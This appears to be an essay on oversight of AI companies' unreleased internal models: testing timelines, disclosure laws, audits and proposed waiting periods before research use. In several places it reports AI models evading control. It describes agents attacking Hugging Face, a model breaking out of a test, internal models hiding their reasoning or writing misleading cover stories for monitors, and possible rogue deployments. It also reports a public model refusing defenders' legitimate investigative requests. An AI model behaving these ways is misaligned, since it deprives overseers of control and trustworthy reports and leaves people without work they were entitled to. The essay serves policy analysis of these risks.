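The people who took websites offline or worked through the night to update them deserve some of the credit for this success. It's also incomplete, because many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Their owners may be exposed for months, and attackers can study the fixes, as they can with Firefox's.

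A similar discovery in WordPress, the popular software for building websites, went less well. Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra search WordPress's code, using a prompt he had adapted from one for hard mathematical problems. The model found a flaw and a complicated way to take over a site with it. Defenders had again found the flaw first with a frontier company's model, but CyberInsider reports that attackers were soon exploiting it on sites that hadn't installed the fix.

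### What incident reports can and cannot show

The public learns about an incident only if someone notices it and decides to publish. Intrusions that weak monitoring tools miss go unreported, so the published cases probably make defenders' tools look better than they are. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim. It has its own AI experts and computing power, and its business is built on open-weight models, which gave it some reason to highlight how well one had worked. A water utility that had to abandon its investigation would have much less to gain from publishing.

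Early reports also leave a lot out. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face didn't name the models that had refused, and it didn't yet know whose models had attacked it. Breached.Company, a site that covers security incidents, corrected its story after four separate accounts came out between 21 July and 26 August. The early coverage had described one agent working over a weekend, but several had worked together for longer.

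Even the later reports have limits. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no large data transfer in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data left. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated independently, but they studied why the models misbehaved, not how well Hugging Face's tools had worked.

None of the three incidents includes a comparison with a better-equipped defender. Nobody knows whether Hugging Face would have caught the agents on Saturday if a frontier system had been reading its alerts, or whether attackers found anything during the 18 days without Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 would have found first. Similarly, if the PHP flaws did little harm, that could be because everyone hurried or because the flaws were harder to exploit than people feared. In December, Irei was still asking whether the industry had overreacted.

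Hugging Face's investigation is the easiest to repeat. The company has the record of all 17,600 actions. It could give that record to both GLM-5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with Mythos's safeguards relaxed, and see how much sooner the stronger model finds the stolen credentials.

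## What evaluators and regulators can see and test

Hugging Face could reconstruct its break-in because its own logs had recorded what the intruders did. Outside evaluators and regulators have no such record of what a model does inside an AI company. A stronger AI model would help them read evidence faster, but the company decides what evidence they get and whether they can test its newest model.

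### Why testing before release comes too late

Outside testing usually happens shortly before a model's public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, compares this with crash-testing a car. Such tests make sense when the danger comes from customers using the product. But a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company, because someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended. A test just before release can't prevent harm that happens earlier, and it does little about theft, since a model can be stolen even if the company stops using it.

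METR doesn't want companies to drop these tests, which can keep customers from misusing a model. It wants them to test earlier as well, at the latest before staff start using a model widely. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before wide internal use, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

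Outsiders often arrive much later. Suppose staff use a model for 15 weeks before its release, which is how long the public waited for a model of the Mythos class, and outside testers get it one week before release. Staff have then used it for 14 weeks before any outsider has looked at it. (Mythos Preview itself did better than this, because Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it by April.)

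### How internal use differs from public use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. Apollo expected internal models to have weaker safeguards than public ones. It also expected companies to give staff, and even other AI systems, privileged access to the internal models and to use those models for their most valuable work, especially AI research.

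According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Some staff can rewrite the model's instructions, so a single employee could make it cause harm, on purpose or by mistake.

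Apollo was particularly worried about a scheming model that helps build its own successors. Such a model could gain computing power and influence over later models without anyone noticing. When Apollo wrote this in 2025, there was no public evidence of how carefully companies supervised their internal models.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning for METR's risk report of February and March 2026. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It didn't think the deployment could survive serious efforts to stop it, but expected this to change substantially within months.

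### How long outside testers get

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long outside testers had with new models. It quotes the testers' reports and the system cards that companies publish with new models.

| Model | Released | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
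| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (biology risks only) | 8 days |

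Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests of large-scale risks. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. The longest, METR's tests of GPT-5 and of o3 and o4-mini, took three weeks, or about 15 working days, though METR received a first version of GPT-5 four weeks before the release. The AI Security Institute had three days with Opus 4.6, 15% of the recommended minimum.

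Apollo also received one version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and another two days after the first. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment. A faster AI assistant might have helped Apollo write the experiments, but some tests take a fixed amount of time. For example, each test of how a model behaves during a two-day project takes two days.

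METR had much longer with GPT-5 than with o1-preview, so the table doesn't show a steady decline. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 seven months before its release, but the system card doesn't state how long any of them had the model.

Chen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked the results, and advises readers to check the originals. Many companies publish no testing times, so these models may not be typical. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for the work on o3 and METR gives three weeks, probably because OpenAI counted only working days.

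### What the law makes companies report

Regulators could make up for short tests by getting information earlier. Kwon and Casper examined the rules in place or under discussion in January 2026 and found three gaps that limit regulators' ability to do this.

Some rules are unclear about which internal uses they cover. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". A company could gradually move a model from experiments into daily work without deciding that the duty had begun. In the EU, much depends on whether using a model internally counts as placing it on the market. The AI Act suggests that it does once the company builds the model into a working system, but this reading is untested.

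Apollo had been more hopeful in 2025, when it reviewed more than 20 laws and bills and found that "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them. California and New York later defined "deploy" as giving a model to a third party, so their laws need separate provisions for internal use.

The rules also suit models that stay the same between assessments, but internal models may change. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model might be far more capable, but the company could treat each change as too small to report. The regulator's next quarterly summary would describe a model that had already changed several times.

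Regulators may not know that an internal model exists, because only the company sees it, without the customers, researchers and journalists who would notice a public model. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask and what to ask for. New York requires large developers to register with the state, which helps it identify the companies but not their models.

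Here is what three sets of rules give regulators:

| Rules | Information about internal models | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential summary of risks from internal use every quarter | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Confidential summary of risks from internal use every quarter | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | General description of the company's safety procedures, with detailed reports only for models placed on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

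Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 is already in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

These are duties to report, which are much weaker than a right to use the model. Suppose a company reports that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. A regulator who could use the model might test this by instructing it to evade the monitor. With only the report, the regulator has to trust the company, because neither state law provides an independent way to check what the company submits.

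Employees can partly make up for this. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report problems, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. Kwon and Casper found no such protection in the RAISE Act. They think insiders may be the only reliable source of information when a company breaks the rules on internal use.

### What outside auditors might add

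Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Its SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The White House wants auditors sooner. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed voluntary safety commitments on 29 September 2026. The government's AI task force also told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

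In December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would cover an internal model that breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July.

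The companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor hasn't examined anything yet.

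Auditors also need something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. For example, companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra would rather outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible than certify what companies already say.

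### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for companies to answer about internal models, in four categories.

- Capabilities: how the models score on tests relevant to AI research, how they differ from public models, and how much of the company's internal AI use they account for.
- Usage: which tasks the models do, and whether they work unsupervised for seconds, hours or days.
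- Safety measures: how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what happens after an incident.

They include public models if the company also uses them for sensitive internal work. A narrower definition would exclude Fable, for instance, even if Anthropic used it to write training code.

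Charnock and colleagues know that companies may not answer every question, so they pick out four for them to answer: which worrying behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, what safety measures they have, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how far internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones. If companies regularly answered the last question, outsiders would not have to estimate the capability gap from a redacted company's chart, as Brinton and dprkay did.

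They want reports every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. Reports tied to releases would miss models that are never released, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still understate the risks, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record can embarrass the company later. This seems optimistic, since someone has to discover the problem first, and a statement can be accurate but reveal little, like Anthropic's August statement about the speed of its research.

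### Which models overseers can use

Some government testers have better access than almost any other defender. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI, the American testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards or none. CAISI can also test in classified settings, and experts from other parts of the government can take part. Its calendar lag may be very short for the models that companies choose to share.

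This access comes from agreements with the companies. CAISI announced new agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its earlier ones. An agreement to test a model doesn't necessarily let the tester use it for other work, such as monitoring other AI systems.

Other governments' access can depend on the US government. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI in September not to share Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The companies had released these models to the public two days before Politico's report. The institute normally tests models before release, so it may have had to start testing these with the versions available to any customer.

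A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it's odd that the institute had so often tested models before their release. American officials may have finished sooner in those cases, or applied the policy less strictly.

The public knows little about how the American tests work. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for information and reached an agreement with the government, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents.

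CAISI's independence is also in doubt. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials, who work in the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Political pressure could affect what the centre tests or publishes, even if its access is good.

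Private evaluators depend more directly on AI companies. METR gets model access and tokens from these companies and uses them for its evaluations, research and engineering. This gives it modern tools, but they come from the companies it investigates.

In its risk report on the four companies, METR acknowledges the drawbacks of this kind of relationship. Any of the companies could have left the project without the public finding out. They could also redact non-public information, and METR set a fairly high bar for objecting. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the conclusions. The companies couldn't veto the final report, though, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR stands by its conclusions, and the access it got was much better than a week with a model about to be released.

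### Why companies limit access

Security is a good reason to keep some details private. If a company publishes exactly how it monitors internal models, an attacker or a misaligned model could use the information to avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues think companies can safely describe how they train models to behave well, but should share the details of monitors and filters only with trusted outsiders.

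Outsiders who see these details often find weaknesses. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also let British and American government testers examine non-public versions of their filters, and the testers found ways to bypass them that the companies could then block. Security is therefore a convincing reason not to publish everything, but a much less convincing reason to deny access to a few careful testers.

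Trade secrets are a broader concern. How a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, and naming a new family of models could alert rivals to a training run long before release. Kwon and Casper add that information given to a regulator might leak, or become public under transparency laws. One remedy is to tell regulators first and publish after a short delay. The delay protects a secret that soon loses its value, such as the name of the next model, but not a training method that stays useful for years.

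The risk of speeding up rivals is harder to deal with. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power into automated research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's assessment. Companies could report confidentially to regulators without speeding up rivals, but the public would still have to trust the regulators' judgement.

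Cotra thinks secrecy hurts the companies too, because competitors find it hard to share details privately and so learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish. Publication also brings in scientists who don't profit from faster AI, and it lets readers judge whether an evaluator did a good job. Cotra accepts some limits on what is published. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

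Some companies may also want to avoid embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues admit that confidential reports can't solve this, since a regulator might still find a company's practices inadequate. They also warn that pressure to publish could make a company less willing to look for problems.

Other industries have found ways to show regulators confidential work. American nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial plans before the trials begin. Kwon and Casper think AI regulators could build on such examples. But an AI inspector would have a harder job, because there is still no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

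## Proposals for narrowing the lag

Outsiders would learn more about internal models through better inspection, but most defenders would still have to wait to use them. In late 2026, several people proposed rules about what an AI company may do with a new model while everyone else waits for access.

### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

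AI companies have used AI for years in small parts of model development, such as writing code that filters data, and Amodei considers that unremarkable. He thinks a model may soon be able to build its successor without any human intervention or understanding, and he wants to stop well short of that.

Anthropic is starting with a voluntary 14-day wait. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

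This rule doesn't require a company to release anything. A company could keep a model private for 90 days and start using it to develop the successor on day 91. So the rule doesn't directly change the calendar lag. It might shorten the lag a little, because a developer gains less from keeping a model secret if it can't use the model for research.

The capability gap shrinks if the rule slows progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimates the slowdown. He assumes, generously, that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Under those assumptions, the rule would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

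If, for illustration, the superhuman researcher would otherwise have arrived after ten months, the same progress takes twelve months under the rule, so the average pace falls by a sixth. If the public gets each model 90 days after the company's staff, the gap shrinks from 6.6 points to 5.5.

Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait throughout, those two milestones would be delayed by about two and four weeks, respectively. In his model, postponing the pretraining run delays them by only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

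In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. If six more generations of Claude take AI beyond human control, six waits would add up to 84 days. Even that is optimistic, because researchers could carry on with the previous model during each wait. Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same.

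The rule's biggest weakness for defenders is that it slows the company down without giving defenders the model. But it could help evaluators a lot. A 60-day wait, unlike a 14-day one, is long enough for the 20 working days of testing that the EU's code recommends, and the company would lose no research time by letting testers in.

A law would also have to define what counts as a new model, or a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For the next 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, it could use that version only for safety testing.

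annawang would let the auditor make an exception in an emergency, for example if a harmful model is already causing damage and a newly trained one could counter it. Without such an exception, a company's own security staff might have to fight a newer model with an older one.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

Patel likes Amodei's proposal but would count only the days on which the model is public. Under his version, no company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been public for at least 90 days. The public version could have safeguards, so Anthropic could use Mythos for research once Fable had been out for 90 days.

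Brinton's rule would limit companies to publicly released models for their internal research and development, but they could use each model from the day of its release.

The 15-week wait between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 shows how much these rules differ. The table treats 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, as the end of training and keeps the release date at 9 June under every rule.

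| Rule | First day of use in AI research | Compared with public release |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 24 February | 105 days before |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March | 91 days before |
| Amodei's 90 days | 25 May | 15 days before |
| Brinton's rule | 9 June | Same day |
| Patel's 90 days in public | 7 September | 90 days after |

The release date wouldn't have stayed the same, because under Patel's or Brinton's rule the company would lose a day of research with its best model for every extra day before release. That would give it a strong reason to release sooner. Early internal access to a model can be a large advantage. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. He said Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before it became generally available, and that it had let OpenAI bring some plans forward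 by six months.

Both rules would therefore probably shorten the calendar lag, but neither would completely remove the capability gap, because a company could still have a finished model that it hasn't released. If it needs four weeks to prepare the release and the frontier advances 26.6 points a year, the public is about 2 points behind by the end of that time. But the company can't use that model to build the next one, so it can't get several generations ahead in secret.

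Brinton's rule covers more of a company's work than Patel's, which would still let staff use an unreleased model for anything except building its successor. Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic would have had to release Model 2 or stop using it for research. Brinton doesn't think the rule would slow progress enough by itself, but he favours it because it's clear, keeps the companies' revenue mostly intact and lets the United States stay ahead of China.

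Neither rule helps defenders when a model refuses their requests. Fable 5 was already public when it refused to help Hugging Face's investigators. A company could also technically comply by releasing a model at a price almost nobody can pay, or with filters that make it nearly useless. Lawmakers would need to set a minimum standard for what counts as public.

They would also have to decide what happens when a government takes a model off the market. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) warns that American developers' flagship products can be suspended with little notice. If the June suspension had stopped Patel's clock, Anthropic would have had to wait until late September to use the model in research. Some people would welcome the extra delay, but it would mean that an order about customers could also halt a company's research.

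All these rules are hard to enforce because the research happens out of sight. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing, including who ran each job, which model they used and what it was for. An auditor could then look for research jobs that used a model too early. Dean and Larsen don't think basic logs are enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies try hard to cheat. Even then, 6% of a leading company's computing could support a lot of forbidden research.

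### Whether a model too dangerous to release is too dangerous for research

Patel's main argument for his amendment is that research is the riskier use. He asks why a company that doesn't trust its monitors to catch a model helping a customer make a bioweapon would trust them to catch a group of AI agents tampering with the training data for the next model. He compares this to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because it's too dangerous for the park.

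*Beware delaying public deployment* explains why misbehaviour during research could do so much damage. An AI capable of taking over would get its goals from training, which an earlier internal model may have run. Once a misaligned model has fully automated the research, checking its successor just before release is probably too late, because the successor may hide its goals well enough to pass.

A company may think a model is too dangerous to release either because outsiders might misuse it or because the model might cause harm on its own.

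Misuse by strangers depends heavily on how many people try. Suppose one attempt in a million gets past the safeguards. If outsiders make a million attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

If a thousand employees make one attempt each, the chance is about 0.1%. The employees are also easier to identify, and few of them want a bioweapon. So a model with perfectly good motives could be unsafe to release but reasonably safe to use for research.

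Conversely, a model could do well in public but be a terrible choice for research, for example if it refused every dangerous request from customers while quietly trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. Patel's claim that the problems of release are a subset of the problems of research is therefore too strong.

The two overlap, mainly in monitoring. But even there, filtering customers' chats for bioweapons differs from checking thousands of lines of training code for sabotage, and a company could be good at one and bad at the other.

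Patel's argument is much stronger when the concern is the model's own behaviour. If a company finds that a model hides its reasoning or breaks out of tests, keeping it from customers doesn't solve the problem, and letting it build the next model could make the problem worse. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview largely because of what attackers might do with it, so the argument is weaker in that case.

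Patel seems to think that 90 days of public use without incident would be good evidence that a model is safe to use for research. AdamYedidia, who otherwise found his essay very convincing, doubts this because a scheming model would have little to gain from sabotaging someone's spreadsheet and might wait for a better opportunity. Patel also suggests that the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research, to keep rivals from using it for that work. The public would then never see the model do the work that the 90 days are supposed to clear it for.

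Public use would still catch some problems, because millions of people would put the model into situations the company's testers hadn't thought of, and some would report what they saw. *Beware delaying public deployment* favors trying models in lower-stakes settings first for a similar reason. For models close to automating AI research, it recommends public release before internal research use.

### Signs that releases may stop

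Companies might instead stop releasing their best models altogether. Mills interviewed more than two dozen people for Axios, and sources described a debate inside Anthropic, OpenAI and the wider research community about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. They said the strongest models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the monitors.

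These sources describe the second kind of danger, the model's own behaviour, which is where Patel's argument is strongest. Anthropic partly agreed with him in its reply to Axios. A spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility includes how it uses models itself, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also mentioned the delay to pretraining, which was meant to allow for more security.

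OpenAI said its releases might slow, but neither company said it would stop releasing frontier models. Both had released strong new public models earlier that month, so the interviews are evidence that the companies are debating the question, not that they have decided it. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, more than two dozen is a lot of people, and Patel expects the same outcome based on the companies' incentives alone.

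If companies stopped releasing their best models, defenders might still get some benefit from them. Some people told Axios that companies could keep these models internal and offer outsiders products built with them for business, science or mathematics. This would be a form of output-only access, which is of little use to overseers.

### What delay does to society's preparation

*Beware delaying public deployment* recommends against delaying a model's release unless the company also slows its development and internal use. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company's public models are months behind its internal ones. Only its staff and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, and hardly anyone else understands what is happening in time to do much about it.

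The essay's examples of delay are Anthropic's caution with Mythos Preview, the export controls on Fable, and US government restrictions on releasing GPT-5.6. None of these stopped the company involved from developing its next model. Legal liability for harm could also make companies slower to release a model without stopping them from using it for research, which harms nobody directly.

The essay argues that programmes like Glasswing, which give a model to selected partners, miss most of the benefits, including a broad public understanding of what the models can do. These programmes also leave out most of the people who might use a new model for safety research or to help others reason better and coordinate.

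Announcements can also prepare people. Anthropic publicly described what Mythos Preview could do two months before the public could use a model like it, and governments and security teams began to respond. But a hospital learns much less from reading about a model than from trying it on its own software, and announcements happen only when the company wants people to know.

The essay is openly tentative. Its conclusion is that policies which delay release might do more harm than good, "but I'm far from confident".

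### The case against faster release

A public release gives attackers the model on the same day as defenders. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in February, attackers could have immediately looked for the same flaws, almost all of which were still unfixed in April. Stokel-Walker calls this a basic dilemma of AI security, since the same tools help both sides.

*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts this argument for the near term but finds the effect over one to five years much less clear, because gradual releases teach people about the risks and let more defenders prepare.

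The right approach may differ between biology and hacking. Defending against a new disease is probably harder than fixing software, but a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests hinders most defenders only slightly. A hacking filter blocks much of what defenders need. A company could therefore release a model early with strict biology filters and relax its hacking filters for vetted defenders first.

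Faster release would also help rivals, and *Beware delaying public deployment* considers this plausibly its biggest drawback. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have less to distil or steal if American companies had weaker models. Faster release gives them more to distil. Patel's idea that the public model should refuse to help with AI research would solve only part of the problem, because rivals can also distil a model from its answers to ordinary questions.

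Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives some reason to worry less about this. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this matters more than a research lead of a few months. As AI improves, computing power supports more AI researchers and workers, so the advantage should grow. Parrack considers ways this could go wrong, such as a failure of export controls. Even if he is right about national power, a Chinese company that distils a strong model could release the weights, which would give criminals access to more of that model's abilities.

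Safeguards can also fail. Fable 5's did within days of its release, though apparently in a minor way. Patel wants companies to finish their filters before release, but his rule would also keep a company from using the model for research in the meantime, so every day spent on filters would delay that research. This could lead companies to rush the testing that makes release acceptable. Amodei's waiting period would have the opposite effect, because a company that has to wait anyway can use the time to test.

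### Stronger security and other middle courses

The lag hurts defenders much more if an attacker steals the newest model. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly got access to Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Project Glasswing launched, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how AI companies protect their internal models. That group had the model before almost any defender outside the company.

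Red-teamers later got into Anthropic's Slack workspace through flaws in other companies' software. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) called it the scariest hack of that period. No disaster followed because the red-teamers were testing defences, but criminals could have tried the same route.

The essay recommends "differential security," in which a company would list every internal model, work out which are riskier than its best public one, and protect those more strongly. The riskier models might include ones without safeguards and ones that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. A weaker model can also be riskier if it can access the systems that train its successors.

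The essay places the leading companies at roughly level 3 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and rogue employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the best state hackers, and level 5, the highest, could plausibly stop most of their top-priority ones. Internal models more capable than the public frontier should have at least level 4 security, or something close to it. Under OpenAI's safety policy, some internal models already need extra protection, but only once they reach its highest risk category, and the policy gives few details.

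Such measures could also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of the company. They make employees' work slower and less pleasant, so the essay recommends that companies ask staff which restrictions they would accept. A bigger drawback for defenders is that better security doesn't give them access to the model. If a company became confident that its secret models were safe from theft, it might feel less pressure to release them.

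Releasing a model to defenders first gives some of them access, and it could be combined with a waiting period. For example, evaluators and vetted security teams might have to get 60 days with a model before the company uses it for research. Attackers would have to wait longer than under Patel's rule, and outsiders would see the model sooner than under Amodei's. But most of the public would still have to wait, and the problem of who chooses the defenders would remain unresolved.

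Another proposal is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. In Dean and Larsen's example, a limit cuts this work from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers. This could slow progress at the frontier and make public models cheaper and easier to get, which would help defenders such as a town council that can't afford the newest model. But it wouldn't make the company release its best model.

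elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find such caps about as good as rules that keep new models out of research, or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap works at once and the other rule does more in the long run. They also distinguish rules that delay only internal use from rules that delay public use as well. For defenders this is a crucial difference, since a delay to both would slow the frontier but keep the new model from them too.

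### What to measure

Choosing between these proposals requires knowing how far each company's internal models are ahead of its public ones, and a public estimate exists only for Anthropic. A release rule would change little at OpenAI if its gap is two weeks, but a great deal if the gap is six months.

To learn who benefits first from a release, researchers could also compare how quickly defenders patch the flaws each new public model finds with how quickly attackers begin to exploit them. They could make the same comparison for a model that went to defenders first. If attackers usually exploit flaws before defenders patch them after a public release, the case for giving defenders a head start is strong. Researchers should measure this separately for software companies and for places like hospitals, which patch more slowly.

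Patel's amendment depends on whether good behaviour in public predicts good behaviour in research. A company could record how often the same model deceives users, evades monitors or exceeds its permissions in each setting, and let outside evaluators check the records. Over several models, these records would show whether the public period gives useful warning of problems in research. But a model that hides its misbehaviour well would look fine in both settings.

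Anthropic's 14-day experiment could show whether staff can separate research on capabilities from their other work, how many exceptions they ask for, and whether an auditor could catch a violation. Lifland values the experiment partly as practice for a longer wait. It probably won't provide evidence about speed. The trend dprkay used for Anthropic's index is 29 points a year, so 14 days amounts to at most 1.1 points, which noise could easily hide. For outsiders to learn much from the experiment, Anthropic would have to publish how often the rule interfered with work and what staff did in those cases.
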